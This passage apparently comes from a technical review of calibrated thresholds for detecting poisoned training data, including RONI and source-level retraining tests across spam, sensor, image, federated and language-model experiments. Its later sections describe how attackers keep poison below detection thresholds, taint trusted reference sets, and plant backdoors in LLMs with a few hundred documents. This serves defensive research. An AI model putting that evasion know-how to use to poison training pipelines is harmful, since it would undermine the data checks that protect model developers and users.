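Nelson scored every calibration message and every suspect on the same three pairs of training and quiz sets, but this reuse is harmless. Once those pairs are fixed, a SpamBayes score depends only on the message, so separate clean messages have independent scores. Rank p-values would therefore be valid if the calibration messages resembled the incoming mail. They would have been little use, though, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 calibration messages is 1/51. At a q of 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag none of 1,000 messages unless at least 393 had more suspicious scores than every calibration message.

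Reusing the clean candidates themselves is much worse, because the formula treats repeated trials of the same segment as independent segments. Suppose a defender tests each of five clean segments 48 times, for 240 trials in all. If clean segments differ from each other by much more than the retraining noise, a suspect segment that is actually clean has about a 17% chance of scoring above all five. When it does, the formula gives it a p-value of 1/241, or about 0.4%.

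The IBM clean trials have a milder form of this problem because they draw overlapping segments from one trusted set. The overlap can make the p-values too low. Running more trials on the same 300 readings would give the p-values finer resolution but would not fix this.

A better design uses a different segment for each clean trial, preferably from a different source. The defender can then use the same base training set and quiz set for every candidate or draw new ones for each test, since both options treat clean and suspect candidates alike. A fixed quiz set may be poor at revealing the poison, but that only lowers recall.

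Suspects can also affect each other's scores. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the clean suspects to be independent, but in the IBM procedure they are not, because the base for testing one device contains the data from all the others. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that p-values for clean points remain valid whatever else is in the batch if the scoring rule and the reference data were fixed beforehand. A base made only of trusted data meets this condition, unlike one made of untrusted segments.

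If each p-value is valid by itself, the defender can protect against any dependence between them by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 12 segments the divisor is about 3.1, so a q of 5% becomes 1.6%.

### A variance correction and its limits

A defender may also split the same data many times and average a suspect's harm over the splits. Suppose there are ten splits, each using 90% of the trusted data for training and 10% for the quiz. The suspect does 1.5 points of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between splits. An ordinary t-test assumes the splits are independent and gives a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63. The p-value for the hypothesis of no average harm is about 0.02.

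But the splits share most of their training data, and the same examples reappear in different quiz sets. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace the usual variance of the average, s²/J for J splits, with

s² × (1/J + quiz size / training size)

In the example, the standard error rises to 0.92 and the p-value to about 0.07. With 100 splits and the same mean and spread, the ordinary standard error would shrink to 0.2, but the corrected one would still be 0.70, because splitting the same data again adds little information after the first few times.

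Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset, using tests with an intended error rate of 10%. The ordinary test on repeated splits rejected true hypotheses far too often. With the correction, the error rate was usually close to 10% or slightly lower, and using more than 15 splits barely improved the test's ability to detect real differences.

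The correction is approximate because it assumes that the loss on a quiz example depends on the size of the training set but not on which examples are in it. The corrected variance can therefore be too high or too low. The assumption is questionable for a small base training set, where the choice of examples matters a lot.

The corrected t-test checks whether a segment's average harm is above a fixed value such as zero, but some clean segments really are slightly harmful. With enough data, the test will correctly detect that harm and flag an honest source. To learn whether the harm is unusual for clean data, the defender still has to test many different clean segments, as in the clean trials.

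### When the reference data contains poison

Recent work has examined what happens to rank p-values when some of the supposedly clean reference points are outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below the cutoff if the outliers tend to score higher than clean data. Let α be the cutoff, n₀ and n₁ the numbers of clean and contaminated reference points, and F the average share of contaminated scores at or below the score that α corresponds to. The false-positive rate is at most

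α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

Suppose 5 of 100 reference segments are poisoned and all five score higher than any clean segment. At a cutoff of 0.05, the rule flags a suspect segment only if at most four reference scores are as high as its own, so the suspect must score higher than at least one of the poisoned segments. The rule flags no clean segments, but it misses any poison that does less harm than all five.

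If poisoned reference segments instead score very low, F is 1 and the limit rises above α. With 5 poisoned segments among 100, it rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. As long as the scoring rule is sound, a few bad reference scores can't cause many false alarms.

Bashari and colleagues tested six image datasets with 5% contamination and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The average false-positive rate was 0.4%, and they detected about half as many outliers as with a clean reference set. Deleting the highest 5% of reference scores more than made up for the lost detections, but raised the false-positive rate to 3.6% because it also removed clean data. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that the false-positive rate after this kind of trimming is at most the cutoff plus the trimmed share plus the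 contaminated share. If each share is 2%, a 5% cutoff could mean a false-positive rate of up to 9%. With the same shares, the limit for a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.4% is 4.4%, which is too loose to be useful.

Bashari and colleagues recommend checking the highest reference scores by hand and removing only the confirmed outliers. With 50 checks, this recovered most of the lost detections, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. They prove that the error is at most slightly above the target if the number of checks is no more than α(n + 1). For comparison, they also used 50 checks on randomly chosen points to build a small clean reference set. With that set, they detected nothing at the 1% level, because 50 points can't give a p-value below 1/51.

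*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about high-scoring contamination in particle physics data. It also says the protection can fail if the contamination is adversarial, the outliers have low scores, or outliers get into the data used to train the scoring model. All three can happen with data poisoning. Poison in a trusted set can enter the quiz data and distort every harm score, which is more serious than a few wrong reference scores.

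### Related tests on training data

Conformal thresholds have worked on poisoned training data with scores that don't involve retraining a model with and without a candidate. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each training image and uses the change in a model's predicted probabilities as the score. The probabilities tend to change less for images with a backdoor trigger than for clean ones, so the method flags images whose score is at or below a low quantile of the clean scores. In tests with ten attacks on five image datasets, it detected poison more accurately than earlier defences, especially when some classes were much larger than others.

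*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey et al., 2025) tests whole data sources, as the IBM method does. It computes a conformal p-value for each example in a small sample from the source, then combines these into one p-value for the hypothesis that the source's share of outliers is no higher than a tolerated level. It then uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select which sources to reject. The tolerated level is useful because a defender may not want to reject a source for a few odd readings. However, the test measures how unusual the data looks, not whether it harms the model, and the paper focuses on honest sources with biased data.

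The random-subset regression that Lin and colleagues published in 2022 may be the closest method to a p-value test on retraining results. To decide which examples have a real effect, it uses knockoffs, dummy variables that behave like the real examples in the regression but have no effect on training. An example has to stand out from the dummies, much as a suspect in a p-value test has to stand out from clean trials. In tests on several image and text attacks, precision was 95% to 100% and recall was 54% to 100%. These tests measured each example's effect on the prediction the attacker wanted to change, which a defender usually doesn't know in advance.

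## What calibrated thresholds achieved in experiments

Most of the experimental evidence on calibrated harm-score thresholds comes from Nelson's 2010 spam experiments and the IBM group's 2018 sensor simulations. In both, the defence worked well against attacks that damage a model broadly. Neither study's main text shows how much the calibration contributed to this success.

### Dictionary attacks on a spam filter

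Nelson took his messages from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails built around email from the energy company Enron. He calibrated as described earlier, with 50 clean messages and a threshold three standard deviations from their median. He then tested the finished filter on about 50 separate messages.

He tested the defence on emails containing the Aspell English dictionary, emails containing common Usenet words, and a simulated "optimal" attack containing every possible word. The defence rejected all of these emails. The table shows the filter's accuracy when attack emails made up 1% of the training data.

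| Attack | Legitimate mail correct, no defence | Legitimate mail correct, with RONI | Spam caught, no defence | Spam caught, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% | 100% | 87% |

RONI's results are the same in every row because it removed all the attack emails and left the same clean messages each time. Under the optimal attack, the undefended filter classified 83% of legitimate mail as spam and marked another 12% as "unsure".

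Every dictionary email scored more than five standard deviations from the clean median, so a multiplier of 5 would also have caught them all. It would probably have discarded less clean mail than the roughly 3% that Nelson lost with a multiplier of 3. But these emails were easy to detect because they were so long. When Aspell emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as all the original training data. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the corpus had more than 5,000 words, so a simple length limit would also have stopped the attack.

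Nelson pointed out that an attacker could get around a length limit by splitting the dictionary across many shorter emails. He tested RONI only on full dictionaries. Each shorter email would probably do less harm by itself, so the wide gap he found may shrink if the dictionary is split.

### Focused attacks

In a focused attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. Nelson ran 35 of these attacks, again with attack emails making up 1% of the training data, and recorded how often the filter still classified the target email as legitimate.

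| Share of the target's words guessed | Target classified as legitimate, no defence | Target classified as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. Even then, about four in five target emails were not classified as legitimate.

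Each attack used about ten emails in an inbox of 1,000 messages. RONI rejected about a quarter of the attack emails overall, and the share of targets that got through rose from 0% to 21%. If it had rejected a random quarter of each attack's emails, seven or eight would have remained, and the attack would probably still have blocked nearly every target. RONI probably tends to reject all of an attack's emails or none, because they all contain the same guessed words and so have similar harm scores. If so, a defender can't count on catching an attack just because it uses many emails.

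Nelson also designed a "pseudospam" attack, in which harmless-looking emails carry headers typical of a certain kind of spam. If the user labels these emails as legitimate, the filter learns to trust the headers. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data, more than 80% of the targeted spam got past the filter, compared with about 10% before the attack. Nelson did not report testing RONI against this attack.

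### Ten honest devices and two compromised ones

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that send training data to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They ran 20 clean trials and set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean of those trials. As in 2017, they compared four models: the filtered model, a model with no defence, a model defended by calibrated RONI, and a model trained only on honest data, which they called perfect detection. They tested each model on 5,000 separate legitimate examples.

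The main experiment used synthetic data with two features, and an attack that changes an example's label and moves its features towards the other class. The classes lay close together, which makes this kind of poison hardest to detect. Ten honest devices supplied 1,000 readings and two compromised devices supplied 200. On average over 20 repetitions, the defence needed at least 100 trusted readings to improve on no defence. With 380, it was almost as accurate as perfect detection.

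The 100 trusted readings needed for any improvement equal one device's worth of data. This may not be a coincidence, because a clean trial would use up a trusted set of that size and leave nothing for the quiz. Baracaldo and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they ran the trials with smaller trusted sets.

But the clean trials can't be the only reason for the minimum. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues used the same attack and the same numbers of devices and readings, but set the threshold to zero and ran no clean trials. The defence still needed about 120 trusted readings. A small quiz set gives noisy harm scores with or without calibration.

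The 2017 version achieved near-perfect detection with 280 trusted readings, 100 fewer than the calibrated version. The clean trials might explain the difference, since removing one 100-reading segment from a trusted set of 380 leaves 280 for testing. The match could also be a coincidence, because the group's pseudocode scores suspect segments on the whole trusted set.

### Up to 70% of devices compromised

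In the next experiment, Baracaldo and colleagues kept the total at ten devices with 100 readings each, used 300 trusted readings, and raised the number of compromised devices from one to seven. The calibrated defence still improved the final model when seven devices were compromised. According to the 2017 text, the uncalibrated version stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

Calibration could plausibly help when most of the data is poisoned. One compromised device may then have a harm score close to zero, and a threshold of zero can miss it. If clean segments reliably raise accuracy, the calibrated threshold is below zero, so the rule flags a segment that leaves accuracy unchanged.

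Calibration only works if clean data still improves the model. In the 2017 results for devices with 10, 50 or 70 readings, the undefended model scored about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, whenever at least 40% of the devices were compromised. Adding one clean segment to such a model might not change its performance. If all 20 clean trials show zero change, the calibrated threshold is also zero, and calibration has no effect.

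The uncalibrated version sometimes worked under heavy poisoning too. With 50 readings per device and half the devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 50% to 83%. So the 2018 result is some evidence that calibration helps when most sources are compromised, but segment size and chance may also have contributed.

### Handwritten digits

Baracaldo and colleagues' other attack uses gradient ascent, which adjusts a poisoned example step by step in the direction that most harms the classifier. They applied it to the digits 4 and 0 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten uncompromised devices and two compromised ones supplied ten examples each, and the results are averages over five runs.

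With 90 trusted examples, the smallest number tested, the calibrated defence greatly improved the model, and with 150 it was nearly as good as perfect detection. Calibrated RONI needed at least 120 to do better than no defence. Even 90 trusted examples were enough for nine clean segments, so this experiment doesn't show how the defence performs when the trusted set is barely larger than one segment.

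The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model trained only on the trusted examples, an alternative that *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) raises for trusted-data defences in general. The honest devices supplied only 100 examples in total, so a defender with 150 trusted examples already had more clean data than the filter could preserve.

### The comparison with calibrated RONI

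The segment defence beat calibrated RONI in nearly all of the synthetic-data comparisons from 2018 and at every trusted-set size in the MNIST test. It was also much faster on training sets of up to 9,500 examples.

Both defences used calibrated thresholds this time, but RONI still judged each example separately, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the threshold. The multipliers probably also differed, if the IBM group kept Nelson's three standard deviations for RONI.

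The settings may also have put RONI at a disadvantage. Baracaldo and colleagues gave it 50 calibration examples, 100 quiz examples and a base training set of 20, and averaged over 10 repetitions. That adds up to 170 trusted examples, more than many of the tests had, and the main text doesn't say how they reduced the numbers to fit. In tests with more than 170, fixed settings would have left the extra examples unused.

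The base of 20 is also much smaller than the 100 messages in Nelson's calibrated experiment. Lin and colleagues criticise RONI for not specifying how to choose the training subsets, a choice that can change both precision and recall. A different base size might have narrowed or widened the gap between the two defences.

### How much calibration contributed

The IBM group compared its segment defence with and without calibration, but put the results in an online appendix, in a Dropbox folder, rather than in the paper. In the main text, the group says that calibrated RONI outperformed the original RONI, which is why the charts show only the calibrated version. This is the paper's most direct statement that calibration helps, but it gives no numbers to support it.

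Comparing the 2017 and 2018 papers can't reliably isolate the effect of calibration, because the experiments may differ in more than the threshold. On the synthetic data, the calibrated method had a slightly smaller minimum trusted set, approached perfect detection later and did better under heavy poisoning. On MNIST, both papers report the same milestones of 90, 120 and 150 trusted examples in nearly the same words. Either calibration made little difference there, or the group didn't rerun the experiment.

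Baracaldo and colleagues say that changing the threshold would trade precision against recall, but the main text reports results only for a threshold of one standard deviation. They measured success by the accuracy or F1 of the final model, so a reader can't tell how many honest devices the rule discarded or how many compromised ones it missed. A filter that removes the two compromised devices and three honest ones could score almost as well as one that makes no mistakes.

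Both studies also had little noise from retraining, because support vector machines and SpamBayes each produce essentially the same classifier every time they are trained on the same data. Using 20 or 50 clean trials gave good results on these models, but may not be enough for a neural network.

### Retraining tests on targeted attacks

Most later experiments with retraining tests used uncalibrated thresholds. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI against StingRay, an attack that adds inconspicuous examples to make a model misclassify one chosen target. It also tested target-aware RONI, a stronger variant that assumes the defender knows the target. This variant adds a suspect example to many small training sets and rejects it if too many of the resulting models misclassify the target. The cutoff error rate was chosen rather than measured on clean examples.

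| Task | Attacks undone by RONI | Attacks undone by target-aware RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Android malware | 0% | 15% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 0% | 40% |
| Predicting data breaches | No result (timed out) | 20% |
| Classifying images with a neural network | Not run | Not run |

The malware results cover only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished in time. In the software-flaw test, RONI undid 40% of the attacks, but the model's overall performance fell to about two-thirds of its original level. This suggests that the rule also discarded a lot of useful data, a loss that clean trials would have revealed beforehand. Calibration alone would not have made RONI effective, though, because StingRay's examples have little effect one at a time. A threshold high enough to keep the clean data would probably have missed even more of them.

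Neither version of RONI has results for the image classifier, because both would have required training more than 50,000 models for each threshold examined. StingRay attacks on that classifier succeeded 70% of the time, with an average of only 16 poisoned images.

### Federated learning

The with-and-without test needs much less computation in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them. The server can test a client by combining the updates with and without that client's, which requires no retraining.

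*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested RONI in this setting with ten honest clients and five "sybils", fake clients run by one attacker. The sybils tried to make an MNIST classifier read the digit 1 as a 7. Across 3,000 rounds, the server scored each update on 10,000 examples covering all ten digits and treated any drop in performance as grounds for rejection.

Every client except one honest client had a harmful score in every round. A threshold of zero would therefore have rejected all five sybils and nine of the ten honest clients, a precision of 36%. The honest clients scored badly because their data didn't resemble the server's mix of digits, so an update from any one of them could make the shared model worse on the rest.

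Calibrating the threshold on clean trials with honest clients would have made it more tolerant and kept more of those clients. But the sybils' total scores were similar to those of most honest clients, and calibration can't separate scores that overlap, so the more tolerant threshold would probably have let the sybils in as well.

Recent work on federated learning sets thresholds in other ways. The RONI baseline in *FedGraM* (2025) ranks updates by how much they increase the error and removes the worst, without using a clean reference. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a defence called SafeFL. One version flags every client whose loss on a synthetic dataset is at or above the median, so it flags at least half of the clients even when all of them are honest. Another version groups the clients by their losses and looks for outliers.

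*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tests the shared model instead of individual clients. If the model's average loss exceeds the last approved version's by more than a fixed factor, the server restores that version and lowers the reputation of every client that took part in the last round. A defender could calibrate this factor by measuring how much the loss varies between clean rounds.

Two other defences come closer to a clean baseline. *GShield* (2025) groups clients by the similarity of their updates, then fits a normal distribution, over several rounds, to the scores of the group it judges benign. It needs no data known to be clean, but it measures similarity rather than harm. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which all clients report steady losses during a warm-up period, and sharp deviations appear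 once the malicious client starts manipulating its reports. Such a warm-up could supply a clean distribution if the attacker waits until it ends.

### A clean-calibrated threshold for language models

The clearest recent success for the rule of mean plus k standard deviations comes from a different kind of test. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* checks finished summarisation models, without access to their training data. The method makes small changes to the opening sentences of a document, such as typing errors or synonyms, and measures how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary:

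sensitivity = (omission rate with changes − omission rate without changes) / omission rate without changes

If a model omits the opening sentences 20% of the time normally and 30% of the time after the changes, its sensitivity is 0.5. The defender measures sensitivity for a set of models known to be clean and flags any other model that scores at least two standard deviations above their mean. The same threshold applies to all model designs and datasets.

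The paper reports that in tests of nine model designs on six datasets, the rule caught every poisoned model with no false alarms. When attackers adapted to the defence, for example by spreading the poison across training batches, it still caught 95% to 98% of poisoned models. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones, so the exact choice of k probably mattered little.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test had included one clean model for each of the 54 combinations of nine designs and six datasets, a rule with a true false-positive rate of 2.3%, the rate for k = 2 under a normal distribution, would have produced no false alarms more than a quarter of the time. Each score here comes from running a finished model on altered documents, which takes far less computation than a retraining test and avoids the noise of comparing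 two training runs.

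## How the calibration fails and how to notice

A calibrated threshold works if clean trials resemble the clean data that arrives later, and if poison lowers performance on the quiz set. Clean trials don't resemble later clean data when the trusted set contains poison, when honest sources are unusual, or when the data or the model changes after calibration. Targeted and backdoor attacks may not lower quiz performance. A defender with no trusted data can't run clean trials.

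### Poison in the trusted set

Defenders often only assume their trusted data is clean. Poison in it can raise the threshold, as the mislabelled batch did in the earlier example, and let more poison through. Suppose 19 clean trials have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a poisoned candidate in the twentieth trial scores 8. The mean of all 20 scores is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 2.0, so a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean moves from 1.0 to 2.4. If real poison scores 2.5 on average, with the same spread as clean data, recall falls from 93% to about 52%.

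The median and the MAD are again much less affected. If the other 19 scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold of one rescaled MAD above the median rises only from about 1.0 to 1.1, and recall stays above 90%.

This protection works only if the poison is concentrated in one or two trials. The IBM procedure draws each clean candidate at random from the whole trusted set. If 15 of 300 trusted readings are poisoned, a draw of 100 contains about five of them, so every clean trial scores slightly too high, none stands out, and the median rises along with the mean. If the defender uses one trusted source at a time as the candidate, a single poisoned source produces an outlier. Checking that source takes some expert time, and the defender then has to rerun only the trials that used it.

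Poison in the quiz examples is harder to notice. Suppose a poisoned segment makes the model misclassify 6 more of 200 quiz examples, for a harm score of +3. Now suppose the attacker has also got 10 similar examples into the quiz set (5% of it), labelled the way the attacker wants. If the segment makes the model predict 6 of those labels, these apparent gains cancel the losses and the harm score is close to zero.

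A defender can check for this by scoring the same pairs of models separately on the quiz examples from each trusted source. If a suspect segment harms performance on every source's examples except one, that source is worth inspecting. The check requires no new training, but the scores are noisier because each quiz set is smaller.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of contamination on a different kind of detector, which finds backdoor triggers by comparing an image classifier's inputs with a trusted set. It reported AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random poisoned input as more suspicious than a random clean one. With a clean trusted set, the detector's three versions had AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.997. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the range fell to 0.878–0.931, and the version that had scored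 best with the clean set scored worst.

Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference, although the test used only 1% of them. If harm scores behave similarly, the main danger is an attacker who can reach both the incoming data and the trusted set. Defenders should therefore collect trusted data through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

### Honest sources that look unusual

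A trusted set can be clean and still give a bad threshold. If all the trusted sensors are on quiet streets, the threshold is too low for an unpoisoned sensor beside a busy road, and running more trials with the same sensors won't raise it.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in a detector of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a finished model misclassifies them. The detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold set on harmless images. In one experiment, they set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless images altered in one particular way, such as by cropping, then tested it on harmless images altered in other ways. This experiment used a research version of the score that compares each image with its unaltered original. The table shows averages over twelve combinations of dataset and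 model.

| Harmless images used for calibration | Cropped images flagged | Flipped images flagged | Noisy images flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Flipped only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three kinds | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on all three kinds brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% for each, but the detection rate was eight or nine percentage points lower than when calibrating on cropped or flipped images alone. A defender who adds busy-road sensors to the clean trials can expect a similar drop, because a threshold that passes more honest sources also passes more poisoned data.

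When the threshold wrongly flags harmless but unusual data, the flagged segments usually share an innocent property, such as location, age or language, and tend to fail again on a retest. The defender can check them by measuring how they affect accuracy on verified examples from similar sources. Training on readings from a busy road may lower accuracy on quiet streets but raise it on other busy roads, whereas crude poison will probably lower it on both.

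The remedy is to verify at least one source of each kind and include its data in both the clean candidates and the quiz set. Covering every kind of source may matter more than the amount of verified data. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for cleaning training data with a small set of expert-verified clean examples, and reports that their distribution across classes mattered more than their number.

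Alternatively, the defender can set a separate threshold for each kind of source. With 20 clean trials per group, three groups take 120 training runs instead of 40. An attacker must not be able to choose the group, because they would put the poison in the one with the highest threshold.

The segments also depend on reliable records of where the data came from. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that an attacker can change a sensor's readings but not the record of their origin, and suggest that sensors sign each reading cryptographically. An attacker who could forge that record could spread poisoned data thinly across many honest segments.

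### Drift

Even a representative clean set goes out of date as seasons change and people replace equipment. There appears to be no published measurement of how quickly thresholds on harm scores become outdated, but Yun and colleagues measured how changed data affected their adversarial-example detector. They set a threshold on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and got 5.58% on 5,000 other images. They then altered the images in five harmless ways. The table shows the share flagged with the old threshold and with one recalibrated on images altered in the same way.

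| Change to the images | Flagged with the old threshold | Flagged after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Three of the changes hardly mattered, while pixelation made the old threshold useless. Moving the threshold fixed the false-positive rate without any change to the detector, but this recalibration used thousands of harmless images. When Yun and colleagues calibrated on only 100 of the original images, the false-positive rate still averaged about 5%, but its standard deviation between repeats was 2 percentage points. A defender with 20 clean trials has even less data for setting the threshold.

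Strict thresholds exceed their intended flagging rate by the largest factor. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues added strong random noise to images and kept only those that the classifier still labelled as before. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images flagged 17.5% of these noisy images, and one meant to flag 1% flagged 12.4%.

Drift can also make a threshold too high. A retrained model usually learns from more data each month, so a segment of fixed size changes it less each time. Suppose the effect of every segment, clean or poisoned, has halved, and so has the noise. If clean scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at calibration, their standard deviation is now 0.5, and the old threshold of 1.0 is two standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, the false-positive rate falls from 16% to 2% and recall falls from 93% to 69%, but the defender sees only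 that there are fewer alarms.

A rise or fall in the share of flagged segments is worth investigating. A sudden rise across many unrelated sources suggests drift, although an attacker with many accounts could also cause one. To look for the cause, the defender can retest a few old clean segments on the current model. If their scores have changed, the cause is the model, its training data or the quiz set. This test can't detect a change in the incoming data, so the defender also needs some recent segments that someone has verified.

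Proper recalibration requires freshly verified data and, with 20 trials, 40 training runs. Recalibrating on recent segments that passed the test avoids this work but sets the threshold too low, because those segments exclude the highest clean scores, which lowers both the mean and the standard deviation. If clean scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold set one standard deviation above the mean falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The false-positive rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, and rises again if the defender repeats the process. The new reference data also includes any poison the test missed.

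### Deleting segments one after another

The defender's own deletions can also make the clean trials out of date. In the earlier example with two compromised devices, deleting one raised the scores of honest devices from −3 to −1, so the old threshold of −1.9 flagged every honest device.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* recommends lowering the threshold as cleaning proceeds. It adapts RONI to work in rounds without a separate clean quiz set. Detection was best when the first round used a high threshold, to remove the most damaging examples, and later rounds used lower ones. As the training set gets cleaner, the remaining poisoned examples do less damage, so a fixed high threshold would miss them.

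Deletions can call for a higher threshold, as in the example with the two devices, or a lower one. Honest data helps less once there is less poison to dilute, so its scores rise, while the remaining poison does less harm, so its scores fall. The gap between them narrows, and a schedule fixed in advance can't show which change is larger. New clean trials after each round at least measure the current honest scores, though 20 trials require another 40 training runs.

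The order of testing can also affect the result when examples are removed one by one, so the procedure in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* shuffles the training data. A defender can check for this effect by repeating the whole procedure in a different order, which doubles the number of training runs. If a device fails in one order but passes in another, the result may depend on earlier deletions or retraining noise.

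### Attackers who stay below the threshold

An attacker can run the retraining test too. StingRay, the targeted attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measures the negative impact of each poisoned example on a model trained with the attacker's own data, and discards any example whose impact exceeds a chosen limit. In tests on an Android malware detector, both RONI and its target-aware variant missed most of the low-impact examples.

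Lowering the threshold caught more of the poison, roughly in proportion, but also caused more false alarms. The attacker can respond by setting a lower limit on the impact of the poison examples. Keeping the threshold secret may not help much, because an attacker with similar data could run clean trials and estimate it. RONI caught some examples that the attacker had measured as safe, because the attacker had underestimated their impact using a sample of the training data.

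Testing whole segments makes this evasion harder, because the attacker has to limit the total harm from each source and use more sources. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 1.0, and the attacker keeps each poisoned segment's average harm at 0.5 points. The rule still flags about 31% of these segments, so getting ten through takes 14 or 15 sources. Needing the extra sources is an obstacle if each one is a physical sensor, but not if anyone can open an account for free.

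### Attacks that leave quiz performance unchanged

A harm score measures only what happens on the quiz set, so it can miss a targeted attack, which might change the model's answer to just one future input. It can also miss backdoors. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that backdoor poisoning doesn't affect a model's predictions on clean test data.

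If the quiz set contains neither the target nor the trigger, poisoned segments can have the same distribution of harm scores as clean ones. Recall then equals the false-positive rate for any k. Averaging more runs or using a larger quiz set of the same kind doesn't change this. A segment that mixes a few poisoned examples with plenty of useful data may even improve the model.

Real attacks sometimes have side effects. On the image classifier, which was 78% accurate, StingRay attacks used an average of 16 poisoned images and reduced accuracy by about 3%, or a little over 2 percentage points. The lost accuracy came from test images that resembled the target. If all 16 images came from one account, a segment test with a large quiz set might detect the drop. Tests of single images would have to detect an average effect of about 0.15 points. An attacker could also reduce the side effects by making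 the poison more specific to the target, but this takes more poisoned examples.

A defender can become more likely to detect poisoning by building extra quiz sets around likely targets. Suppose an attacker poisons a company's filter so that it wrongly blocks half of all bids from a competitor. If a general quiz set of 200 messages contains two of these bids, the poison causes one extra mistake on average, for a harm score of half a point. On a separate quiz set of 50 such bids, it causes 25 extra mistakes on average, for a harm score of 50 points.

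Adding quiz sets requires no extra training because the defender can score the same models on all of them. Each added set does require labelled examples and its own clean distribution, and using more sets requires a higher threshold. With ten sets, a Bonferroni correction that keeps the total false-positive rate at 5% limits each set to 0.5%, which raises k from 1.64 to 2.58 for a known normal distribution.

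The defender also has to guess the target correctly. Backdoors are harder still, because the quiz examples would have to contain the right trigger.

Target-aware RONI undid at most 40% of StingRay attacks, so knowing the exact target doesn't guarantee success either. Applying the same test to whole segments might do better, but the paper includes no experiment on this. The target-aware test is most practical after an incident, when the defender knows which input the model got wrong and wants to find the data that caused the error.

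### A few hundred documents in a language model

Large language models make these problems worse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so adding clean data did not dilute the attack. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with poisoned fine-tuning data.

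The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned documents are about one in a million. A defender who tested every document with k = 3 would flag about 350,000 clean ones, even if scores were normally distributed. Fewer than 0.1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned, even if the test caught all 250.

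Recall would probably be very low. The harm score measures one source's effect on a general quiz set, and that effect is likely to shrink as the training data grows, even though a backdoor of fixed size keeps working.

Retraining also takes too much compute for the ordinary procedure, since 20 clean trials would mean training the full model from scratch 40 times. Testing on a small model is more realistic. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training the smallest model in these experiments takes less than 1/400 of the compute needed for the largest. Forty small runs would take about a tenth of the compute of one large run. Because 250 documents were also enough to compromise the small model, these runs could reveal a suspect source's effect, but only on quiz examples that contain the trigger. Fine-tuning data is easier to test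 because each run is much shorter.

### Working without trusted data

When there is no trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues score each device only on evaluation data from the other devices and use a threshold of zero. If a device fails this test, they remove its data from both the training and evaluation parts.

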